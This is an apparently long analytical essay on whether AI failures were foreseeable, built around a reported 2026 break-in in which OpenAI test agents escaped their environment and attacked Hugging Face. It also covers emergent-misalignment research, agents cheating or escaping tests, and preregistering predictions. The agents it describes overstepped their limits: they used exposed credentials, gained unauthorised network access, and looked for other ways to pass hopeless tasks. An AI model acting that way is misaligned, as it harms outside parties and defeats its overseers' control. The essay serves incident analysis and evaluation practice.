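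The general principle easily passes the test of dates, because engineers were designing for failed barriers long before 2026. An engineer who knew nothing about OpenAI could have said in June that its test environment would probably have holes. Horatau went further and identified this particular hole as the one that mattered, but did so five days after OpenAI had explained what went wrong. A review by engineers who hadn't heard about the incident could test whether the flaw was obvious, though a security review from before July would be better evidence.

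In comments that Stokel-Walker gathered soon after the disclosure, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the testing "totally normal" and said that the field had been doing it for years. But he also thought that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world. Those opinions are compatible, since a whole industry can be careless. Still, if companies had run tests like this for years without breaking into anybody's servers, OpenAI's staff had some reason to expect the same of the next one.

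Calling the break-in an isolation failure may also understate the models' role. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't think better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Recorded Future criticizes OpenAI, but still finds it notable that the agents could choose and combine so many steps on their own. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the attack belonged to failed attempts, and a human intruder might have given up. Horatau more carefully describes the result as a joint product of the model and its environment, which seems right to me. If so, years of experience with weaker models would have made a flawed environment look safer than it was.

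### What was on paper before 21 July

The table sorts the earlier records by the four things that a person may mean by calling the break-in foreseeable.

| Sense of "foreseeable" | What somebody had recorded | Who recorded it | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models were capable of it | Success in tests of hacking, including takeovers of simulated corporate networks | AISI, Irregular and others, according to Epoch AI | Test results, but no chance of a real break-in |
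| The models were inclined to do it | Agents that cheated, escaped from tests or covered their tracks | METR in May 2026, according to The Decoder; Hamin and Edelman on cheating, by April 2026 | None in The Decoder's account or in Hamin and Edelman's title and introduction |
| Some failure of this kind would happen | The same 44 incidents, and a general warning about control in 2024 | METR; Toner, in Senate testimony | None that The Decoder or Toner mentions |
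| This break-in would happen | Unauthorised messaging and internet access in May, an alert on 27 June and a compromised service on 5 July | Staff at OpenAI, internally | None in OpenAI's account of those events |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. The last row contains signs of trouble inside OpenAI, but no prediction that agents would attack Hugging Face. No row contains a probability for a break-in of this kind, although somebody may well have recorded one elsewhere.

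After the break-in, 14 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put a 7% chance on someone confirming before 2027 that the agents had taken the weights of any OpenAI model (the files that make up the model). That forecast will be easy to score, but it was made too late to show what anyone expected in June.

### Why warning signs look clearer afterwards

The signs in the last row did come before the break-in, but this does not mean that anyone who saw them should have known what was coming, because such signs can also appear in runs that end well. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1% of test runs end badly, and that an alert goes off in 90% of those runs and in 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 end badly, and 90 of those produce an alert. The other 9,900 end well, but 495 of them also produce an alert. Of the 585 runs with an alert, then, 90 end badly, or about 15%.

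The staff saw all 585 alerts, and about 85% of them led to nothing. An investigator who starts from the disasters finds an alert in nine out of ten of them and may think that the staff ignored an excellent warning. But that rate doesn't show how often an alert leads to a disaster, which is what the staff needed to know.

The problem gets worse when the investigator can choose what counts as a sign. If 50 kinds of odd but harmless event each occur independently in 5% of runs, the chance that a given run contains at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. So after almost any failure, someone who reads the logs will find an oddity that looks like a warning.

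OpenAI's report describes an earlier event that may seem like a warning only in hindsight. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. After the July break-in, this looks like a rehearsal, but OpenAI has found no evidence that the two are connected. Agents presumably did strange things with other companies' services that spring too, and nobody has had a reason to list them.

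A more informative possible warning sign is that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The lack of solutions was on record before the break-in, but the company worked out during its investigation why it mattered so much: the agents that looked for other ways to pass were the ones with hopeless tasks. Looking for unsolved tasks is now a useful check before running a test, but their presence in the July evaluation is a poor basis for blaming people who had not yet made the connection.

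The same caution applies to remedies. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI has partly tested the system on the same case it used to improve it. A high detection rate, like the 90% in the example, also means little until we know how often the monitor flags harmless runs.

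Several warning signs together can be much stronger evidence than one. In the example, an alert is 18 times as likely in a bad run as in a good one. If a second alert were just as informative and independent of the first, the chance of a bad ending would rise from 15% to about 77%. If the second alert only came from the same problem as the first, the chance would stay at 15%. OpenAI's signs probably fall between these two cases, since the messaging that a team noticed in May was closely related to the activity behind the June alert.

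By July, OpenAI also had evidence beyond alerts, because agents had taken over an internal service during a test. It therefore had more reason to expect further trouble when it decided to resume testing on 7 July than it had at any point in May. But it also had reason to think the risk had fallen, because it had removed credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge how reassuring that should have been.

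### When a 15% risk is enough to stop

None of this excuses the decision to let the run continue in June, since even an unlikely disaster can justify a cheap precaution.

Suppose that stopping a run to investigate costs $50,000, that a bad ending costs $1 million, and that stopping always prevents it. Without an alert, a run with a 1% chance of ending badly has an expected loss of $10,000, so stopping every run isn't worthwhile. Once an alert has raised the chance to 15%, the expected loss is about $150,000, three times the cost of stopping. Over 10,000 runs, the company would pay about $29 million for 585 stops and avoid $90 million in damage, even though 495 of the stops would be unnecessary. If each stop cost $200,000, the company would do better to let runs continue even after an alert.

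The answer also depends on whose losses count. If $800,000 of the damage falls on another company, the developer's own expected loss after an alert is about $31,000, and a developer that considers only that loss will continue the evaluation. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI stopped its evaluation.

OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. They no longer have to believe that a disaster is likely, which makes sense when a 15% chance is enough to justify a pause. The rule will produce many pauses that look pointless afterwards, and hindsight will make the staff who ordered them seem overcautious.

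To judge the on-call staff of 27 June fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts they had received that spring, how many had been false alarms, and how much disruption a pause would have caused.

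## Studies that asked for predictions before the results were known

Without a recorded probability for the Hugging Face break-in, people can only reconstruct how likely it seemed in June. A few studies of AI avoided this problem by asking people, and more recently AI models, to make predictions before the results were known.

### A survey about insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o further on examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with security holes that nobody mentions. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave harmful advice and sometimes praised Nazis. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and the effect mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

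Betley and colleagues call the result "a coincidental discovery" in their conference slides. They had trained the model for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own habits, and noticed that it rated itself as poorly aligned with human values.

Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Respondents read a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible experiments and results, and rated how surprising each one would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans described the survey in a thread quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, but he didn't give the number of respondents, how the team chose them, or how they rated the other results. He later called it "a little survey" in an 80,000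 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

The respondents were in the same position as Slovic and Fischhoff's foresight group. Mixing the real results with others also made it harder to guess which ones the team had found. But a long list of imagined misbehaviour may contain many items that researchers would call highly surprising. If the respondents rated most of the list that way, we can learn little from their ratings of the real results. They also rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate how wrong they were.

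The team ran the survey because it had already found something odd. If a laboratory runs 200 experiments and asks colleagues to predict only the strangest result, the colleagues will look like poor forecasters even if they could have predicted the other 199. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that this result surprised researchers, but it doesn't measure how predictable AI models are in general.

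### People who said they had expected it

After publication, some people on Twitter called the result obvious. One, posting as Will, argued that a model trained to undermine human interests in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans replied that researchers asked beforehand had not expected it. Will accepted this but disagreed with those researchers. The survey can't settle that disagreement, because it measured what its respondents expected and Will wasn't one of them.

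Another commenter, Colin Fraser, claimed that he had predicted the result but was still surprised by it. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, he had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways. That was correct, but it would also have been correct if the model had become rude or started writing worse poetry.

Two referees for *Nature*, both of whom knew the results, also disagreed in their published reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The first called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising" because the two seem so different. The second wrote that it "isn't surprising" that narrow training could have broad effects, and cited a 2024 paper which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. If so, training on one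 subject could switch off refusals on every subject.

The researchers replied that this was a different phenomenon. A model that has stopped refusing will help a user who asks for something harmful, whereas their model gave harmful answers to innocent questions. In another version of the experiment, the team trained the model on numbers with bad associations, such as 666. *On Emergent Misalignment* similarly points out that nothing in the research on refusals implies that such a model would start to praise Hitler.

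The second referee's opinion may have shifted. In the first report, the referee called the observation original and referred to "an unexpected generalisation effect", but also mentioned the research on refusals. The referee used the phrase "isn't surprising" in the second report, after several follow-up papers had proposed explanations. One would expect this order if explanations make a result look more predictable. One might also expect it from a referee pressing an argument about novelty, and a single case can't show which explanation is right.

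The supplement to the Nature article *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. The claim ends a defence of the word "emergent", which the team uses for abilities that one couldn't predict from weaker models, so the team had a reason to stress that the result was unexpected. Still, one specific prediction dated before February 2025 would be enough to refute the claim.

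### How much there was to predict

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. According to figures a critic cites in a comment on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, but only 5.7% of the time on the questions the team had fixed in advance. The critic adds that a version of GPT-4o trained only to stop refusing harmful requests scored 5.2%, which is practically the same. The second referee's comparison with refusals therefore looks stronger on the questions fixed in advance, though the team found clear differences between the two kinds of model elsewhere.

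The second referee also pointed out that the rate on the questions fixed in advance was around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The team answered that those questions were meant to show that the effect extended beyond the original eight, and that a newer model, GPT-4.1, had much higher rates on them. It also argued that the exact rate matters little, because a model that tells users to kill themselves even a few percent of the time is a serious problem.

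That is good evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't help someone score a prediction. If a researcher had predicted in January 2025 that more than 10% of GPT-4o's answers would be misaligned, the prediction would have been right on the eight selected questions and wrong on the others.

Later studies have found a wider range of results. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misaligned answers up to 40% of the time after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, compared with 6% for an open-weight model trained on the insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and response length largely explained why a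 few good examples had at first seemed to cure it.

The measured rate of emergent misalignment also depends on the scoring method. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual method overstates the effect by counting some types of response that do not really fit the definition. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rate shifts substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Someone could therefore defend or attack nearly any loosely worded prediction about emergent misalignment by choosing which study to cite.

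These doubts have a limited effect on the survey, because respondents were most surprised by the kind of thing the model said, and the model did say those things. A researcher who thought that training a model on insecure code would never lead it to praise Hitler was wrong whether the rate was 20% or 2%.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in July 2025, gives a clearer comparison because people forecast a number that METR then measured. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

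The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Economics experts forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts forecast a 38% reduction. AI instead increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it but needed about 119.

If METR had published only the slowdown, many readers would probably have found it easy to explain. The developers already knew their projects thoroughly, so they had little to gain from a tool that lacked that knowledge, and checking its work took time. The developers and the experts could have reasoned the same way beforehand, but on average they expected a large gain. Their forecasts make it hard to claim that everyone knew AI would slow such developers down, though the averages don't rule out that a few individuals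 expected it.

After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time, by 20% on average. Nobody had told them the result, so this was not hindsight bias. They had done the tasks themselves without noticing what the measurements showed. People involved in an AI incident may have the same difficulty. A developer who watched an agent work doesn't necessarily know what it did or how well, and may honestly misreport the outcome as well as what they had expected.

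METR started a second study in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

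The original forecast of a 24% time saving was therefore badly wrong for the tools of early 2025, but might have been close for the same developers using later tools. Someone who says they always expected AI to speed up experienced developers could be right about the trend even if they would have mispredicted the trial's result.

### Models that predict machine-learning experiments

Researchers have also begun to test AI models as forecasters. A model that was never exposed to an experiment's result can't be biased by hindsight, so in principle it could stand in for a foresight group when every suitable person already knows the result. But its estimate is useful only if it predicts well.

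Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs across eight past competitions from the website Kaggle. Three AI models proposed the ideas and carried them out. The researchers asked for half the changes to improve the program's score and for the other half to be plausible but worsen it. Five models then read the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the changed lines of code, and predicted the new score. The analysis covers 269 ideas because some runs failed or produced no usable prediction.

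The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas, and the worst, Kimi K3, did so for 69%. Predicting the size of a change was harder. The best model's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.49). Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 0.94 on a task about toxic comments and 0.39 on one about dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. A model's overall record is therefore a poor guide to how well it will predict results on an unfamiliar task.

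Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model systematically underestimates large changes. When an idea improved a score by two standard deviations (twice the typical spread of outcomes on that task), the best model had predicted an improvement of about 1.2. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show this pattern, so the pattern alone does not show that the models are too cautious. Suppose ten ideas look equally good, and a forecaster predicts an improvement of one point for each. Five of them improve the score by two points and five do nothing. The forecasts are right on average, but anyone who looks only at the five successes will see five underestimates.

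A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the models' predictions were somewhat too bold, not too cautious. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. For the other four models, the average was between 0.6 and 0.7. These averages are slopes of the line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. For Opus 5.5, the slope is the R² of 0.49 divided by 0.61, the slope of the line that predicts forecasts from outcomes.

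Alerts seem more reliable than they are to someone who starts with disasters and looks back for the alerts that preceded them. Investigators of agent failures can make the same mistake. If they look up earlier risk estimates for only the worst incidents, the estimates will nearly always seem too low.

These experiments measured how well a program performs, not whether an agent breaks a rule. The competitions are also old and public, so the models may have learned from discussions of what worked in them and could be less accurate on new problems.

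### Research agents that predict their own experiments

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) reduced that risk by starting from seven language-processing papers that had come out only in August and September 2026. Six AI models read each paper and proposed five small follow-up experiments, sometimes working alone and sometimes as a team of copies. For each experiment, the proposing agent stated in advance what result would count as success, such as an improvement of at least five percentage points, and estimated the probability of reaching it. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those the proposers had ranked last.

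Running every experiment avoids the selection problem in the survey on insecure code, because readers can see how accurate the forecasts were for dull experiments as well as surprising ones.

The agents' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192, where lower is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Using the success rate from the other papers as the forecast for every experiment would have scored 0.240. The agents' forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, but left a lot of uncertainty about how the experiments would turn out.

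Kanke also gave the forecasting task to a fresh copy of each model, which saw only the original paper and the five short proposals. The agents had read the paper's code, searched the literature and designed the experiments themselves, but their forecasts were not measurably better than those of the fresh copies. The agents' Brier score was better by 0.006, with a confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the six fresh copies' forecasts gave a score of 0.179, slightly better than the agents' own.

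In this study the insiders' extra knowledge made little difference, at least once they had written a clear description of the experiment. This differs from the common assumption that a system's builders are best placed to foresee its behaviour. Kanke notes that the result may be partly due to the study's design, since each proposal had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out. The finding doesn't mean that outsiders could have judged the risk as well as OpenAI's staff in June 2026, who knew about alerts and earlier misbehaviour that no outsider had seen.

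The study also gives an example of how much the definition of success matters. For one paper, four proposals tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three proposals had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth had set it at 8 points and failed. An agent that gave the fourth a high probability of success would have scored badly even though it was right about the underlying question.

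Because the agents wrote their own questions, their scores are hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra had the best Brier score on its own experiments, 0.120, but it set strict thresholds and only 20% of them were met. A forecaster who said 20% every time would have scored 0.160. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.222 on questions where the event occurred 55% of the time, and saying 55% every time would have scored about 0.248. So part of GPT-6 Astra's advantage comes from asking questions whose answer was usually no. A commentator could likewise build a good record on AI failures by predicting every week that no disaster will happen.

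### Models that predict their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well AI models predict their own misbehavior. They measured how often each model misbehaved in various situations and asked it to predict those rates. The study used nine existing evaluations of behavior such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving in to a user who is wrong. It covered nine models from six laboratories, with three of the models tested both with and without extended reasoning.

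They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means a model's predictions rise and fall exactly in step with its behaviour across situations, and 0 means they don't track it at all.

| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
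| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models that saw only a description of the situation could barely predict their own behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer because a user objected, whatever the subject. Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions, but the models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models' predictions reflect rough knowledge of how AI assistants behave and little special knowledge of themselves.

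On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models also predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, but they had correctly predicted in their plan that models would understate their own rates.

A developer who released an agent because it had said it would never delete a customer's files would have had very little evidence that it was safe. A model's statement that it might misbehave also wouldn't prove that the developer had a specific warning, because the model would probably have said much the same about any other AI agent.

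The last row of the table is more useful for judging whether a failure was foreseeable. Other models' measured behaviour was usually the best guide, and its correlation with a model's own behaviour reached 0.89 on the evaluation of cheating. But the correlation was −0.09 on one evaluation of agents that have to follow a company's policies. In settings like that, knowing which situations earlier agents had failed in would not have helped anyone predict where a new one would fail. The correlations concern which situations are riskier for a model, so a high correlation doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the overall rate of misbehaviour.

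Blandfort and Pawar set out their main claims in a dated plan before scoring the final test data, and they report that three outcomes did not hold up as stated. For example, in their earlier data, the small advantage that models had in predicting themselves was concentrated in two evaluations, but that pattern disappeared in the final test. Without the plan, they could have presented the final pattern as the one they had expected, and readers could not have checked.

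### Expert panels and forecasting sites

Panels of experts can show what a field expected at a given date, which a single commentator's memory can't. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The study asked experts in biology and biosecurity when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030. When researchers ran the test in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 already matched such a team.

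This is strong evidence against later claims that biologists foresaw that capability. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, who might have given earlier dates. It also concerns a model's capabilities rather than its behavior.

Dated forecasts of agent misbehaviour are much rarer than forecasts of capability. Neither the Metaculus question about OpenAI's model weights nor Cotra's forecasts for 2026 can show what informed people would have said in June about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

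A forecasting site would also have trouble measuring expectations about such an event, because it usually has to rely on public information. Suppose forecasters think there is a 40% chance that some company's agent will break into an outside system this year, and a 50% chance that the public will hear about it if it does. They should then put the chance of a publicly confirmed break-in at 20%. After a confirmed break-in, a critic could cite the 20% as proof that forecasters had thought the event unlikely, even though they had put the chance of a break-in at 40% and the lower figure reflected their doubt that it would become public.

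## How to record a prediction about an AI agent so that it can be checked

Evaluators can add to the few dated forecasts of agent misbehaviour by recording their own before a planned evaluation, in seven steps:

1. Name the exact model version, its tools and prompts, and the number of runs.
2. Write down each event and the rule for deciding whether it occurred.
3. Collect probabilities separately from people who have seen no results.
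4. List the pilot runs that have already taken place and who has seen them.
5. Seal the record with a date that outsiders can check.
6. Run the evaluation as described and keep the logs.
7. Have someone else apply the rules and calculate the scores.

Most of this method comes from preregistration, which has long been required for clinical trials and is now common in psychology. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) adapts the practice to AI and provides a template.

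### Describing what will run

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers record the dated version of the model (for example, "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than just "GPT-4"), the settings that control randomness, and the limits on time and output. They also record the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can change what a model does. If they reach the model over the internet, they should add the date of access, since the provider may update the model without changing its name. For an agent, they should also describe its tools, memory and network access.

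Vaccaro shows why such details matter with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward a number that someone has just seen. The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of one experiment. For each version, Vaccaro calculated an index on which zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher who reported only some versions could conclude that AI models are anchored much as people are, that they aren't anchored at all, or that their estimates move away from the anchor.

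The simulation shows that a prediction such as "language models will show anchoring" can be right or wrong depending on which version someone runs. It doesn't show that researchers choose convenient versions, and part of the spread presumably reflects real differences between the models and between the questions, and part chance. Predictions about agents also depend on the version, since the set-up alone could change the rate of attacks in OpenAI's test more than a hundredfold.

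A forecaster interested in a general tendency can list several versions in advance, promise to report the results for all of them, and say how to combine those results, for instance by taking the average or the worst. Vaccaro points out that committing to three models and reporting all three gives much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting the three that "worked".

The number of runs matters because many predictions about agents are about whether something happens at least once. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once is about 10% in 10 runs, 63% in 100 runs and almost 100% in 1,000. Two forecasters who agree on how often an agent misbehaves can therefore give very different probabilities if they have different numbers of runs in mind.

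### Writing the event and its rule

The prediction "The agent may try to get around its restrictions" can never turn out wrong, because "may" fits every result. A version that could turn out wrong is "In at least one of 200 runs, the firewall log will show that the agent sent a request to an internet address not on the attached list, whether or not the request was blocked."

The rule also has to cover runs that crash and runs in which the agent refuses the task. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to decide beforehand whether to exclude such runs, repeat them or count them. If another AI model will judge the logs, the record should also include that model's version and instructions. Researchers can test whether the rule is too vague by giving two colleagues a few invented logs, including borderline ones, and comparing their verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the researchers can reword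 the rule before the runs begin.

A prediction from August 2026 shows why a precise rule is useful and why it is hard to write. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) studied groups of 32 agents that exchange messages about whether a claim is true. Fukushima used measurements of single agents to predict that groups would stop settling on the wrong answer once each agent read messages from fewer than about 6.4 of the 31 others, on average. The test used groups in which at most eight agents started with the right answer. The share of these groups that ended up agreeing on the wrong answer was supposed to drop below 20% around the predicted point.

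That share fell from 98% to 75% as the agents read less. This was the predicted direction, so Fukushima could have called the result a success if the prediction had been looser. But the prediction failed under the written rule, and Fukushima reported that it had.

The rule itself was also flawed, because the theory described where groups would end up if they talked indefinitely, but the experiment stopped after eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds using the theory's own assumptions, about two-thirds of the groups still ended up wrong near the predicted point, so the prediction could have failed even if the theory had been right. It failed mainly because the agents reacted to the wording of the claims differently than Fukushima had assumed. Forecasters can avoid this kind of flaw in a rule by simulating the planned evaluation first and checking that a correct prediction would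 pass.

A more basic objection is that the worst failure may not be on anybody's list. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, note that new kinds of harm are hard to foresee even when they seem predictable in hindsight. They add that checklists may narrow the range of harms people think about. Having forecasters write their own lists of possible failures before they see anyone else's should therefore help. Boyarskaya and colleagues also recommend consulting outside specialists and people the system may affect.

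The record can also include a catch-all event, such as "the security team opens an investigation into something not listed above". If the forecasters gave it 15% and an unlisted failure occurs, they can show they allowed for a surprise, but they can't claim to have foreseen that particular failure. If they gave it 1%, they were either unlucky or too confident that their list was complete.

### Collecting the probabilities

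Forecasters should write down their estimates before they discuss them, because people who hear a senior colleague say 5% may move their own estimates towards it. Each forecaster should also say which documents they have read and give a sentence or two of reasoning, because a number alone may not be enough, as Cotra found with the revenue forecast.

The record should keep each person's answer as well as the average. If nine people put the chance of failure at 5% and one puts it at 95%, the average is 14%, an estimate none of them gave. After a failure, a reader may want to know whether anybody expected it, and can only find out from the individual answers.

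Researchers using Vaccaro's template also report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. A team that tried 15 prompts may have chosen the one that gave the expected result, though trying that many is not necessarily wrong. For forecasts of failures, the list of pilot runs shows how much the forecasters already knew, which may be less than they thought. For example, an agent that misbehaves in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 pilot runs without an incident.

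Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who find it hard to see the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easier to try many versions and report only one, which makes a public commitment more useful.

When an evaluation is inexpensive to run, it is also easy to run it first and "predict" the result afterwards. Researchers using the template must confirm that they have not started collecting data, but Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie. An evaluator could make this cheating harder by choosing some of the tasks at random after everyone has sealed their predictions. Someone who had secretly run the agent would then know how it generally behaves, but not how it would do on those tasks.

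Pilot runs sometimes show that the evaluation needs changing, for example because the tasks are too easy. Vaccaro's template allows such changes if the researchers write the rule for them beforehand, such as switching to harder items when accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. They can then collect new probabilities for the revised version and keep the old ones on file.

### Sealing the record

Publishing predictions before an evaluation can change its result. An agent with web access might read them during the test, and a later model might learn them in training. If an agent reads that its testers expect it to search for passwords, it might avoid doing so or get the idea from the prediction.

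Forecasters can commit to a prediction without revealing it by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length computed from the text. After the evaluation, they publish the text, and anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the earlier string. In Kalzumeus' *Dropping hashes*, removing one full stop from a sentence changes its hash completely. According to NIST, the US standards agency, approved hash functions should make it infeasible to find a text that produces a given string, or to find two different texts that produce the same string. The first property keeps the prediction secret, and the second stops the forecaster from replacing it with a better one later.

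People can guess a short prediction from its hash. If they know the wording of the event but not the probability, they can hash all 101 versions from 0% to 100% and see which one matches. The forecaster can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and can later publish the string with the text. George's *Sealed Predictions* describes a free web service that does this automatically.

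*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a similar method for test questions about dangerous subjects. Experts publish the questions with hashed answers, so an AI developer can check an answer it already has without learning a new one. The method mixes the question into the hash and uses a slow hash function so that guessing takes longer. That may be enough for technical answers with many possibilities, but it would not protect a percentage, because someone could still try every whole number from 0 to 100.

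A hash can show that a text hasn't changed, but not when it was written. Someone could write a "prediction" after seeing the results, hash it and set the computer's clock back. Fukushima stored the hashes and times of the predictions in the project's own repository, and describes them as "local records, not a third-party registry". Such records help a careful researcher avoid changing a prediction by accident, but outsiders have to trust the researcher about the dates. There is little reason to suspect backdating in this case, because few people would invent a prediction that failed.

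A registry lets outsiders rely on the date without trusting the forecaster. The best-known registry for psychology is the Open Science Framework (OSF). Researchers can never edit or delete an OSF registration, according to its *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*. They can keep it private for up to four years, and they can withdraw it, though some basic information stays public after a withdrawal. The University of Manchester's *OSF changes* reports that the OSF was due to stop accepting new project pages on 16 November 2026 but would still accept registrations. The Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing* attributes this to a lack of funding. Forecasters may therefore want to file the same hash in more than one place. They must also keep the exact text, because nobody can check the hash without it.

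Posting a hash on a public site that the forecaster doesn't control also works. George quotes a LessWrong user who did this in January 2011 so that they could later show that a prediction "was not just obvious in hindsight". The user chose the hash function SHA-1, but researchers have since produced pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a new record should use a stronger function such as SHA-256.

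A person can still seal many predictions and reveal only the successes. Suppose a commentator seals 20 predictions, each of a different failure with an independent 5% chance. As in the earlier example, the chance that at least one comes true is 64%. The commentator can then reveal that one and look perceptive. Private OSF registrations make the failed predictions easier to hide, because outsiders who look for them see only "page not found", as *Addressing Fear of Scooping on OSF Preregistrations* explains.

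George's service deals with this by publishing every prediction automatically on a fixed date and not letting users delete any. But a user could still spread predictions over several accounts or websites. Users also have to trust George not to decrypt their predictions early.

A laboratory can largely avoid the problem by putting all its predictions about an evaluation in one file and publishing a single hash of it, along with the number of predictions and the date when it will reveal them. It then can't prove that it made one prediction without showing the rest. Readers should give no credit for a sealed prediction that wasn't announced this way. Once the file is public, later models may learn from it, so the laboratory should be careful about using the same tasks again.

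### Running the evaluation and judging the result

Forecasters have a reputation to protect, so someone else should decide which events occurred. That person should have the rules for judging each event and the agent's logs, but should not see the forecasters' probabilities until they have judged every event.

Checking a prediction should also include checking the software that grades the runs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a serious error in 4,320 runs of a widely used agent benchmark. To determine the correct result, the benchmark's grading function reset the database and ran the reference solution, but it did not restore the agent's version afterward. Chen's own software then graded the database again and often gave the agent credit for the reference solution. When Chen replayed the recorded actions on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3%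 to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

A prediction that the agents would succeed in at least 90% of the runs would have been right by the original grades but wrong by the corrected ones. Chen could correct the grades only because the logs contained every action. Chen also recommends tests with known answers, such as checking that the grading software fails an agent that does nothing and passes one that follows the reference solution. Whoever judges the predictions can run both tests in advance.

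Evaluations don't always go to plan, and Rubin (2025) thinks this undermines much of the case for preregistration, as he explains in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*. If researchers may depart from their plan after seeing the data, nobody knows how many departures they would make if they repeated the study many times, or how often those departures would lead to a false finding. Rubin concludes that a registered plan that allows such departures makes the strength of a test no clearer than having no registered plan.

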